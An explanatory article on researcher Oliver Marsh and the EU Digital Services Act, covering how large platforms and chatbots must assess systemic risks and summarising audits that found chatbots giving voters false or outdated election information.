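# Oliver Marsh on chatbots, elections and systemic risk under the EU Digital Services Act

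## Who is Oliver Marsh, and what does the Digital Services Act require?

Oliver Marsh is a researcher and policy analyst who studies how online platforms and artificial intelligence affect politics. In 2023 he joined AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated systems, and since November 2026 he has been associate director for digital policy at Demos, a cross-party think tank in London. Much of his work concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law that sets duties for online services, with the heaviest duties for the largest platforms and search engines. Some of those search engines now include chatbots, programs that write answers to ordinary-language questions. Voters can ask a chatbot when an election takes place or what a party stands for, and the answer may be wrong. Marsh has worked on how outsiders can detect such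 errors and what the DSA requires companies to do about them.

### Marsh's career and AlgorithmWatch

Marsh took a degree in natural sciences and history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, then a doctorate in the sociology of social media at University College London, according to *Dr. Oliver Marsh*, AlgorithmWatch's staff biography. In his thesis, he examined how emotion and rationality interact online. He then worked in the UK government, where he helped set up the Rapid Response Unit, a counter-disinformation team in 10 Downing Street. Demos' *Oliver Marsh* (2017), a think tank profile updated in November 2026, also lists a digital teaching fellowship in the Cabinet Office and the post of head of EU data adequacy at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Data adequacy is the EU's formal recognition that another country protects personal data well enough for it to flow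 there freely, which became urgent for Britain after Brexit.

Outside government, Marsh analysed online harms for the think tank Demos; CASM Technology, a company that studies online conversation; and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which works on extremism and disinformation. In June 2017, two weeks after a British general election, Demos published *Activists, Not Bots*, his analysis of accounts that had tweeted #VoteLabour. He was also cautious about claims of manipulation in *Europe's Digital Services Act*, an Alfred Landecker Foundation interview from early 2024. He said he was "a little sceptical" of the fear that floods of fake posts would trick people into changing their votes, since it could patronise voters and ignore their real concerns. He did not rule out the danger, particularly in close elections.

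AlgorithmWatch hired Marsh to lead a project called "Auditing Algorithms for Systemic Risks". Like the organisation itself, the project combined research and journalism with campaigning. AlgorithmWatch's *New project* describes a plan to develop procedures for assessing algorithms, try them in practice and press for their adoption, with advocacy aimed mainly at the DSA and the EU's AI Act. The Alfred Landecker Foundation, a German foundation, funded the project because algorithms can spread hate speech and disinformation and had largely escaped outside scrutiny, according to its *Auditing Algorithms for Systemic Risks*. AlgorithmWatch as a whole has a wider set of funders. *AlgorithmWatch*, a page by the German foundation Schöpflin Stiftung, puts the foundation's own grant at €215,000 a year and lists other foundations and two German federal ministries as co-funders, but no company that runs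 a major chatbot.

Marsh described his plans in AlgorithmWatch's *New audits for the greatest benefits possible*, an interview from the second half of 2023. He said the DSA named some systemic risks but didn't specify what made them systemic or how to measure them, and he wanted to work out what a good audit or assessment would look like. His colleague Michele Loi had already published early ideas on this. Marsh also planned to study how the DSA could protect coming elections, especially the 2024 European Parliament elections, and to help researchers and civil society groups use the law's new rights. By early 2024 his plans were more concrete. He told the Alfred Landecker Foundation that AlgorithmWatch would ask Microsoft for internal data to extend its research on the Bing chatbot, and that it was building a "risk repository", a collection of possible examples of systemic risk for the European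 Commission to use.

He later became AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, responsible for research and partnerships on the DSA and the AI Act and for connecting that research to its campaigns. At Demos he still works on the governance of AI and digital platforms. In November 2026 he also joined the Online Information Advisory Committee of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ofcom (2025) set up the committee, as Britain's Online Safety Act requires, to advise it on misinformation and disinformation.

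### Which services come under the strictest duties

The EU adopted the DSA on 19 October 2022 as *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The law mostly governs how companies run their services. It does not prescribe which lawful content they may carry, a point Marsh thought people often missed. Articles 33 to 43 set out the duties for the largest services, and most of these duties recur every year.

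Suppose, for example, that a search engine with 60 million monthly users in the EU adds a chatbot. Shortly before a German state election, the chatbot tells some users that the vote is a week later than it is, and anyone who trusts the answer will miss the election.

The strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has formally designated. A service qualifies for designation when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Commission usually relies on the company's reported figures, though it may use other information. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. If the service stays under the threshold for a whole year, the Commission must end the designation.

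The invented search engine has enough users, and the European Commission has already designated it, so the new chatbot is part of a service that the strictest duties already cover. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI offers as a standalone chatbot, had no such duties until 31 August 2026, when the Commission published *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, includes three designated search engines: Google Search with 364 million monthly users, ChatGPT with 159.1 million and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million.

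Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain why a chatbot can count as a search engine by pointing to Article 3, which defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT fitted that definition once it could search the web. But it can also answer without searching, and the 159.1 million figure covers only users of the search function. It is therefore unclear whether the DSA's strictest duties would apply if ChatGPT gave a wrong election date from its training data alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a good case that they would, because a company must also assess the "related systems" of its service, and the chat function may be one. As of November 2026, the Commission had not yet made available the text of its decision, which might settle the question.

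### Assessing and reducing the risks

Under Article 34, a designated service must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from its design, its functioning or the way people use it. The article sorts these risks into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them human dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression and information, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
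- negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being.

For every group except illegal content, the article covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a company cannot wait until damage occurs. Beyond this list, the law does not exactly define "systemic risk", and the term's scope is disputed.

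A false election date fits most clearly under effects on electoral processes, and it can count even if it isn't illegal content. Article 34 requires an assessment when the duties first apply, at least once a year after that, and before the company launches any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. In the invented case, the company should therefore have assessed the chatbot before voters could use it if the chatbot was likely to have such an impact. The company itself initially makes that judgement.

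The assessment must weigh the severity and probability of each risk. For a chatbot, probability depends on how often it errs and how many people ask the question. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, observes that a harmful answer given one time in a hundred could be a high risk if millions of people make the request. The company must also consider regional and linguistic differences, which matter because a chatbot could handle national elections well in English but fail on a state election in German. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the authorities on request.

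Article 35, on mitigation, requires a service to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found. It lists eleven kinds of measure, including changes to a service's design, tests of its algorithms and clearer information for users, but the company chooses among them. To deal with the wrong date, the company could correct the system that retrieves election information, direct users to the electoral authority, or block election questions altogether. Blocking would also withhold correct answers, and the article requires companies to pay particular attention to how their measures affect fundamental rights.

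Companies get some guidance on these choices. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks and has done so for elections. The national authorities that help enforce the DSA, called Digital Services Coordinators, sit on a European Board for Digital Services. Each year the Board publishes a report on the most prominent risks and good ways to reduce them. It published its second on 1 July (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

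### The audit and what the public gets to read

At least once a year, the company must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance. To keep the auditor independent, Article 37 bars firms that have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, fees that depend on the result, and audits of the same company for more than ten years running. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor adds recommendations, and the company has a month to set out how it will carry them out or justify not doing so.

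In the hypothetical case, the auditor would examine whether the company had properly assessed the chatbot's risk to elections and whether its measures met the legal standard. AlgorithmWatch separately runs external tests, in which outsiders question a chatbot and check its answers without being commissioned by the company.

The company sends its risk assessment to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Article 42(4) gives it until three months after it receives the audit report to publish the results of the assessment, its mitigation measures, the audit and its response to the audit. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* says that the Commission designated the first group of services on 25 April 2023 and that their assessments were due on 25 August. European Partnership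 for Democracy's *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* says that the public first saw the reports in November 2024, about fifteen months after that deadline. The European Parliament elections took place in between, in June 2024. On a similar timetable, a voter who received the wrong date could not learn what the company had known about the risk until well after the election.

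Companies may also remove passages from the public version if these would reveal confidential information, weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. They must still give the authorities the complete report. Under European Commission guidance, they must give a reason for each redaction and cannot declare a whole report confidential.

### Researchers' access and enforcement

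Companies choose what to include in the published reports on their own services, but Article 40(4) lets researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU or judge whether a company's mitigation works. Researchers apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, who must approve them as "vetted researchers" if they meet the conditions. Among other things, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The coordinator in the company's country of establishment makes the final decision, and for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that country is Ireland.

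A team investigating the wrong date might request data on how many people had asked the chatbot about the election and how many had received the false answer. The company would then have fifteen days to seek a change to the request. It could do so only if it did not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It would have to propose an alternative, and the coordinator would decide within another fifteen days. Article 40(12) separately covers data that anyone can already see on the service. Researchers at non-profit bodies can use this rule without belonging to a research organisation. These rights depended on authorities that were slow to start work. In early 2024 Marsh complained that Germany's coordinator would not have its legal powers until April at the earliest, two months after the official date.

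Only the Commission can enforce the special duties for designated services, although a national coordinator can ask it to examine a case. The Commission can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to explain its algorithms. If it suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings. The company may then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the Commission decides that the company has not complied, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. It can also impose a fine of up to 1% for incorrect or misleading answers to its questions.

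To find the invented company in breach, the Commission would have to show that the company failed in its duties, not just that the chatbot gave the wrong date. The company might, for instance, have launched the chatbot without a required assessment, or known of the errors and done nothing effective about them. Such a case could easily outlast the election. In urgent cases where users risk serious damage, Article 70 lets the Commission order interim measures on the basis of an apparent infringement. The Commission has acted quickly around a vote before, though with a milder measure, when it ordered TikTok in December 2024 to preserve data in connection with the Romanian elections.

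As of early November 2026, the European Commission's list records three fines under the DSA: €120 million for the social network X, €200 million for the online shop Temu and €550 million for its competitor AliExpress. It also records an investigation, announced in January 2026, into X's recommender systems and its built-in chatbot, Grok. Google Search and Bing have each received four requests for information, and the list shows no formal proceedings against either. The only entry for ChatGPT is its designation.

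## How often did chatbots give voters false information, and how was this tested?

In 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates influential algorithms, checked 1,374 answers that Microsoft's Bing Chat had given to questions about upcoming elections. Their joint study, *Generative AI and elections* (2023), found factual errors in nearly a third of the answers. The study lists Marsh's colleague Michele Loi as a contributor, but not Marsh, who presented the first results of a follow-up in August 2024.

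### The 2023 audit of Bing Chat

Bing Chat, which Microsoft renamed Copilot in late 2023, combined OpenAI's GPT-4 language model with Bing search results. The researchers tested it on the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election on 22 October. To find out what voters might ask, they held a workshop with political scientists, communication researchers, computer scientists and journalists from public broadcasters. They turned the ideas into question templates with gaps for a party, candidate or topic. Native speakers translated the templates, which gave 3,515 prompts in English, German, French and Italian.

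The researchers put these prompts to Bing Chat in a sock-puppet audit, a test in which automated browsers imitate ordinary users. For each question, a fresh browser with no search history connected through an internet address in Germany or Switzerland, with matching language and region settings. It opened Bing Chat's public page, submitted the prompt and saved the answer with its links. This method records what people see when they use the finished product, including the effect of any filters, but not how answers change for someone with an account and a history. Microsoft's CAPTCHAs, puzzles used to block bots, repeatedly interrupted the collection between 21 August and 2 October.

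Thirteen coders sorted the answers into three groups. An answer had a factual error if it contained plausible but wrong information or something entirely made up. An answer without errors was evasive if the chatbot declined the question, answered a different one, objected to its framing or warned that the information might be incomplete or out of date. The remaining answers counted as accurate. The coders found factual errors in 420 answers (30.6%) and classed 538 (39.2%) as evasive and 416 (30.3%) as accurate. One passage in the study swaps the percentages for factual errors and accurate answers, but the figures given here match its charts and its counts for each language.

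Because so many answers were evasive, the headline figure understates how risky a direct answer was. Of the 836 answers that were not evasive, half contained an error. (The true risk to someone who received information was somewhat lower, since some "evasive" answers gave correct information with a warning attached.)

The chatbot did best in English, where 52% of its answers were accurate, compared with 28% in German and 19% in French. French answers had fewer errors than German ones (24% compared with 37%), but only because the chatbot evaded 58% of the French questions. When it did not evade the question, its error rate was about 56% in French, 57% in German and 28% in English. The questions differed between languages, which may explain part of the gap.

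*A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers*, a conference paper by Romano, Angius and colleagues on the same data, explains how the team chose the answers to code. The team dropped all the Italian answers, a miscellaneous group of prompts and 38 further groups that it considered irrelevant, too vague, repetitive or faulty. For questions that the browsers had repeated often, it favoured German and French over English. Three Swiss questions supplied 216 of the 1,374 coded answers. The 30.6% therefore describes this selection and cannot be read as the share of wrong answers that real voters received. Most answers were also checked by only one coder, with a second consulted when the first could not decide, so there is little evidence of how often two coders would have agreed. The coders did have two training sessions and a later meeting to settle difficult cases.

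The two publications also give different sizes for the full collection. AlgorithmWatch counts 5,759 answers to 867 prompts, while Romano and colleagues count about 5,561 answers to 3,433 prompts. Both use the same 1,374 coded answers, so the discrepancy does not affect the error rate.

Some errors concerned facts that were easy to look up. On 21 August, the chatbot dated the Hessian election to 28 January 2023 and named a former state premier who had retired from politics as the conservative candidate. Three days later, it gave the right candidates when asked the same question, but a week after that it again listed outdated ones. Over thirteen runs, it answered correctly about a fifth of the time. Its accuracy did not improve as the elections approached, which suggests that a lack of published information was not the cause.

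Other answers could have damaged reputations. The researchers asked the chatbot in German to explain the corruption allegations against a Swiss member of parliament. It falsely replied that a pharmaceutical lobby group had paid the politician to support cannabis medicines, that an anonymous source had told the press, and that a parliamentary inquiry was under way. The question assumed that allegations existed, which made it a harder test than a neutral question about the candidate. But a voter who has heard a rumour might well ask it that way.

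### What Microsoft changed in 2023

Shortly before the October elections, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that it had made significant improvements and recently corrected some of the answers. It also advised people to choose the chatbot's more restrictive "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, although the site still defaulted to "Balanced", the setting the researchers had used.

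The researchers then repeated the six prompts by hand and added 14 that Microsoft had not seen. The chatbot now reported Bavarian polls correctly and gave short, accurate answers about a scandal over an antisemitic leaflet involving Bavaria's deputy premier. It had earlier recommended four Telegram channels for news of the Swiss election, three of which were extremist or had extremist tendencies. Now it declined to recommend any, and it answered the German question in English. But it still matched Swiss candidates to the wrong cantons. In two of three new runs about corruption allegations, it again produced a baseless story, and it repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about Bing Chat's errors as a source. Microsoft had evidently fixed particular answers but not the underlying fault. The sample was small, and AlgorithmWatch called the retest exploratory.

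### The 2024 tests before three German state elections

A year later, AlgorithmWatch and CASM Technology ran a much larger test of chatbots before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024 and in Brandenburg on 22 September. In *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, Marsh (2024) presented interim results from 512 prompts and 107,021 answers, collected between 29 July and 12 August. AlgorithmWatch's final report, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, covers 817 prompts and 598,717 responses up to 30 September. The prompts covered 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions. The interim coding scheme had categories for refused, inaccurate, cautious, incomplete, biased and harmful answers. An answer could be both accurate and cautious, so the categories do not correspond to those of 2023.

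The researchers questioned Copilot through its public website. Technical barriers prevented them from automating their use of the websites for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, so they used each company's API, which lets software query a model directly. A public chatbot can have instructions and filters that don't apply to the API, so the two can answer the same question differently.

On the public website, a safeguard stopped Copilot from answering about 35% of election questions in August and about 80% by the end of the study. When Copilot did answer, manual analysis found clear factual errors in only about 5–10% of cases, and 93% of the answers included links, mostly to reliable sources.

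The researchers queried the models through their APIs and found inaccuracies in 45% of Gemini's answers before the first two elections and 60% before the Brandenburg vote. The rate was about 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for the newer GPT-4o, and neither rate changed much between the two periods. Outdated information was a common fault in the GPT models. Several models also extrapolated from very little material, for example by giving wrong names for the new party Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht or merging a candidate with other people of the same name.

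Google objected that voters normally use the Gemini app or website, not the API. It could not reproduce the false answers there, and in its own tests Gemini blocked election questions as intended. AlgorithmWatch agreed in its final account that Gemini's website was extremely effective at blocking such questions, so the errors should not affect normal users. It still asked why the API lacked the same safeguards, and whether the errors could reach people through other products that use Gemini, such as search. The 60% figure is therefore evidence about the underlying model and not about what voters in Brandenburg saw. The same caution applies to the GPT figures. OpenAI did not respond to AlgorithmWatch's request for comment. Microsoft said that Copilot relied on highly ranked search results and that the company was monitoring the elections to improve its systems.

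### What more blocking does for voters

Suppose people ask Copilot 1,000 election questions and 5–10% of its answers contain a clear error, regardless of how many questions it blocks. The first two rows below use the overall blocking rates from August and the end of September. The last row uses 2%, the blocking rate AlgorithmWatch found for some prompts about parties or candidates.

| Questions blocked | Answers given | Answers with a clear error | Answers without one |
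|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 650 | 33–65 | 585–617 |
| 80% | 200 | 10–20 | 180–190 |
| 2% | 980 | 49–98 | 882–931 |

Raising the rate from 35% to 80% prevents between 23 and 45 false answers, but it also withholds more than 400 answers with no clear error. Voters who turn to the electoral authority's website instead are better off, but those who give up or ask a less careful chatbot may not be.

Assuming a constant error rate may also make the safeguard look more effective than it was. Copilot blocked about 80% of questions on election procedure, which have official answers, but let through far more questions about people, and other models had produced invented scandals on that subject. If Copilot's answers about candidates were less reliable than the rest, the error rate among the remaining answers would have risen as blocking increased. AlgorithmWatch therefore asked companies to extend their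 safeguards to individual candidates and to guide users to information written by people.

### Did the research improve Copilot?

AlgorithmWatch reported its findings on the September 1 elections to the companies, then used the Brandenburg election to check whether anything had changed. Copilot's blocking increased, but AlgorithmWatch saw no response from the other companies. It concluded that its research had substantially improved Copilot's safeguards in German.

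The sequence of events is consistent with that conclusion, but the retest had no control group, and Microsoft might have tightened its filter as election day approached even if it had not heard from AlgorithmWatch. The researchers could have withheld a comparable set of questions from Microsoft, as they had done on a small scale in 2023, and compared the two sets afterwards. Google and OpenAI cannot serve as the control group, because their products were different and the researchers accessed their models by another route.

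Copilot's blocking had already changed sharply for other reasons. According to *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft promised new safeguards in spring 2024, after the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* and AI Forensics showed that Copilot could produce election propaganda. Another blocking layer appeared in May, the same month the European Commission pressed Microsoft for internal documents on Copilot's risks.

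The researchers then tested the layer with 1,000 prompts in ten languages, each run twice. On the European Parliament election, Copilot blocked 93% of prompts in English but 28% in Dutch and 23% in Greek. When they repeated part of the test by hand three months later, they found by chance that blocking had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. This shows that Microsoft could change the filter drastically within months and without public explanation. It does not contradict AlgorithmWatch's result, because the retest did not include German. AlgorithmWatch's report may well have prompted the September increase, but a comparison of before and after cannot separate its influence from Microsoft's other reasons to act.

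### Who tested chatbots before the European Parliament election?

Marsh had planned to give special attention to the European Parliament election of June 2024, but AlgorithmWatch's account of its chatbot series lists no test on that election. Other organisations did test chatbots on it. *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024), by the Berlin-based Democracy Reporting International, describes putting ten questions to four chatbots in each of ten languages, 400 questions in all. Copilot and Gemini each gave 12 incorrect answers out of 100, ChatGPT-3.5 gave five and ChatGPT-4 gave two. Each chatbot also gave 15 to 18 partly correct answers.

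Those scores were generous because the graders accepted vague answers that were not inaccurate, and because four of the ten questions were about political judgement rather than procedure. The chatbots did worse on procedure. Gemini gave the wrong election day in four languages, and three of the four chatbots explained how to vote by post in Portugal, where voters could not do so.

*Inconsistent and Unreliable* (Weinmann and Allen, 2025) reports that when Democracy Reporting International repeated the exercise in June, Gemini now blocked every question on the electoral process. Copilot blocked them in English but still gave wrong or partly wrong answers in other languages. ChatGPT almost never withheld an answer and still gave false information. Stanusch and colleagues also found that Gemini answered only 2% of their election prompts, while ChatGPT blocked very few.

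*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used bots to query Copilot and ChatGPT in five EU countries just before the vote. It measured which parties the answers mentioned, not whether the answers were true. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family, but the analysis covers only 128 answers from the two chatbots.

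### What tests found in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a month before Germany's federal election, Weinmann and Allen asked six chatbots 15 questions about the electoral process, each in German and English. Gemini and Copilot answered none of them. Out of 30 answers each, the premium version of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok gave two that were false or misleading, the standard ChatGPT gave six, and the search tool Perplexity gave ten. Such answers were more than twice as common in German as in English. Weinmann and Allen preferred a blocked answer to a misleading one and urged every provider to block election questions, as Gemini did. Companies have since replaced the models in this test and the others in this section, so the scores describe only older versions.

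GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice* describes a study of Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election by the civil liberties group Liberties. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini fictional voter profiles based on the parties' positions. In 96% of responses, the chatbots mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot. When a profile matched the opposition party Tisza, which went on to win, ChatGPT failed to recommend it 90% of the time. Tisza had risen quickly after 2024, so older training data may explain part of the failure. Liberties did not claim that the advice affected the result.

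Most of the other recent tests concern the United States. An early baseline dates from January 2024, when AI Democracy Projects (2024) had election officials and other experts question five leading models. Fortune (2024) reported that all five failed to varying degrees on basic questions, such as where to find a polling place.

Later results for some products were much better. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, but in none of the 402 responses the organisation collected in January and February 2026. Part of that improvement may reflect the test itself, because the second round covered three states instead of six. During that round, Google also began replacing many written answers with lists of links, which contain few claims to get wrong. Correct answers also left things out, and ChatGPT's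 list of candidates for governor was incomplete in 88.9% of cases. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* likewise reports that newer models make fewer obvious errors than earlier ones but give less complete information than state and local sources.

A harder test in June 2026 found more problems. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put ordinary voter questions to six models in ten US states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete answers, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, and every model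 did worse than in English.

The language gap that AlgorithmWatch had found in 2023 thus persisted in much newer systems. The problem with APIs also persisted. The researchers used them for five of the six models and warned that voters might see different answers in the public chatbots. They also asked each question only once per model, state and language, so small differences between models are uncertain. The models were more dependable on deliberately misleading questions, and none endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

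Other 2026 studies found higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots found basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. These percentages do not measure the same thing as States United's, because a long guide gives a chatbot many more chances to make a mistake than a question about a single deadline.

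The most recent figures date from October 2026, just before the US midterm elections. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the study, in which the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for a non-profit. Of the answers about the practicalities of voting, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

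## What should count as a systemic risk, and who should judge it?

The DSA lists the areas in which systemic risks can arise, but it doesn't state how serious a problem must be to qualify. So even an accurate count of a chatbot's errors doesn't settle whether they amount to a systemic risk. When Marsh asked outside experts in 2024 how they would apply the term, he included AlgorithmWatch's own findings about Bing Chat among the doubtful cases.

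### Seven doubtful cases

For *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, Marsh (2024) and his colleagues first built the "risk repository" he had announced, a collection of more than 30 real cases. From these they chose seven "grey area" cases. Each had features that people associate with a systemic risk, such as large scale or a close link to a service's design, but also a complication, such as thin evidence or a conflict with another right. The seven cases were:

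- faked audio clips of a politician that circulated on Facebook and Instagram during an election in Slovakia;
- Amazon's French shop, where 71.7% of results for Covid-related searches contained books by authors known for spreading misinformation;
- Bing Chat's errors about the German and Swiss elections;
- a Facebook post urging transgender people to kill themselves, which Meta originally decided to leave up, a decision that its Oversight Board overturned;
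- TikTok's automatic filtering, including at least 20 words that kept users' comments from appearing in Germany;
- a study of 252 American users of Twitter (now X) that linked use of the network to lower well-being and more outrage over the following half hour;
- X's decision to allow political advertising again.

AlgorithmWatch asked the experts to pick cases, argue for and against calling each a systemic risk, and explain their conclusion. Five experts, mostly from civil society organisations, sent full written responses. Marsh also discussed the cases at three events in spring 2024, and in June he used them to develop a hypothetical case for a workshop that included representatives of the large platforms.

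### What the experts disputed

The experts disagreed about whether something must have a proven or probable effect outside the platform to count as a systemic risk. Election disinformation, for example, might spread widely but be unlikely to change a result, and nobody may be able to tell whether it did. Some participants thought it unrealistic to demand proof of impact, since the law is about risks. Others wanted to weigh severity, probability, the number of people affected and how reversible the harm is, as human rights assessments often do. Critics replied that these criteria are hard to apply to new functions with no track record.

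A related dispute was about measurement. Shared metrics would let regulators compare services and track them over time, and would make it harder for a company to adjust its method until the result looked good. But a company might then focus on improving its score and neglect the harm. Marsh gives the example of election disinformation, where it is easier to measure how accurately a platform detects false posts than how those posts affect voting. If regulators favour what they can measure, they may give more attention to a small risk than to a large one that is harder to measure.

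The experts' disagreement over who should judge was clearest on free speech. Most of the risks listed in the DSA push companies towards restricting content, which often conflicts with the duty to protect expression. Some participants thought each company should set out its own way of balancing the two and follow it openly and consistently. Others thought the possible damage to society was too serious to leave that choice to the companies.

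Participants often asked whether a company had neglected a simple and fairly uncontroversial remedy, such as better-resourced moderation, and they found this question easier to agree on. They tended to see such neglect as clearer evidence of a breach than any argument about whether the risk was "systemic enough".

Marsh concluded that researchers do not need to agree on a definition of systemic risk, because they do not make enforcement decisions. In his view, their different approaches often complemented each other, and a strict definition that required causal proof or exact probabilities would exclude useful work. But he saw a danger in understandings of the term diverging too much. For instance, national authorities must decide which data requests concern systemic risk, and companies and auditors could come to treat those decisions as informal precedent.

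Five responses are too few to show how common any of these views is, and Marsh warned against treating them as representative. He also merged the views he heard, partly because many of the events had confidentiality rules, so readers cannot tell how many people took each side. Experts who found the vague term unworkable may not have replied, which weakens his finding that researchers could work with it. The exercise still shows that informed people can examine the same case and reach different conclusions.

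### How the dual-track approach would work

Researchers may be able to tolerate that disagreement, but a company facing a fine needs to know what standard it must meet. Marsh and Loi (2025), in *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks ensures flexibility and transparency*, therefore propose separating research from compliance. In the research track, authorities would interpret "systemic risk" broadly, especially when deciding on access to data or funding. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research body within the Commission, and the European Board for Digital Services would collect the research and openly assess its quality, without naming a single best method.

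In the compliance track, the Commission and the national coordinators would follow clearer, partly standardised procedures to decide whether a company's assessment was good enough. Companies could still choose their own methods, but they would have to justify their choices and conclusions against the collected research. Outsiders could use the same research to challenge them.

The Slovak audio clips show how this might work. They purported to record Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussing how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Meta left the clips up, and fact-checkers labelled them after some hours. Marsh cites press criticism that Meta's policy on manipulated media mentioned video but not audio.

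Suppose Meta called the labels a success in its next assessment because nearly every copy eventually received one. In the research track, one team might estimate how many people had heard the clips before the labels appeared, while another might survey voters on whether they had believed them. Neither team would first have to prove that the clips changed votes. The Centre and the Board would collect both studies and assess their quality.

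In the compliance track, Meta could keep its own measure, but if the research showed that most people had listened before the labels were added, it would have to explain why the labels mattered. A Slovak fact-checking group could cite the same research to challenge Meta's conclusion. The Commission would then decide whether the assessment was good enough, using a procedure both sides knew in advance.

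The procedure would expose a weak argument, but it would not decide whether Meta should have removed the clips or only labelled them. Someone would still have to weigh free expression against the integrity of the election. Marsh and Loi also leave open what "good enough" means. The two tracks would share institutions, because the Centre belongs to the Commission and the national coordinators sit on the Board. The bodies that decide which research is sound would be closely tied to those that enforce the law, which could gradually limit the research track to work that enforcers find useful.

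### Can criteria or courts settle the question?

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue offers some of the detail that the dual-track proposal lacks. In *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA*, Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) divide severity into scale (how intense the harm is), scope (how widely it spreads) and remediability (how far it can be undone). They judge likelihood by a platform's characteristics, past incidents and outside conditions such as an approaching election.

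For the Slovak clips, a researcher would ask how damaging the false accusation was, which groups heard it and whether a label could repair the harm before polling day. Meta's reported gap on audio would count towards likelihood. Using these criteria would make studies easier to compare than the free-form answers Marsh collected. It would not settle whether a risk is systemic, because Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues set no threshold and leave the final judgement to regulators and, in disputes, the courts. They agree with Marsh that no single method is enough.

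Marsh and Loi also report that some researchers fear a broad, vague definition would give companies and the Commission too much discretion, and that companies would restrict lawful speech to be safe. Marsh and Loi propose keeping the concept broad for research while making the rules for enforcement clearer, but this protects speech only if someone writes those rules.

On 19 November 2025 the EU's General Court supplied part of the definition when it rejected Amazon's argument that a marketplace cannot pose systemic risks because, unlike a bank, it does not belong to a system of interconnected institutions. Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?* explains that the court defined systemic risks by their scale and impact, as risks that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. Marsh's participants had reached a similar view in 2024, when they generally found it too restrictive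 to require that a risk affect several platforms. A 2026 post on the blog EU Law Analysis accepts this reading of the judgment but denies that the judgment makes ideas from financial regulation irrelevant.

The ruling leaves it unclear whether false claims about an election in a small country can count as a systemic risk. Slovakia has little more than 1% of the EU's population, and each of the three German states in AlgorithmWatch's 2024 tests has fewer people than Slovakia. Palumbo concludes that a risk confined to users in one member state may still arise at EU level, and notes that the court recognised an EU-wide democratic process. But the case was about Amazon's designation, so the court did not have to decide how many voters a false claim must reach to pose a systemic risk.

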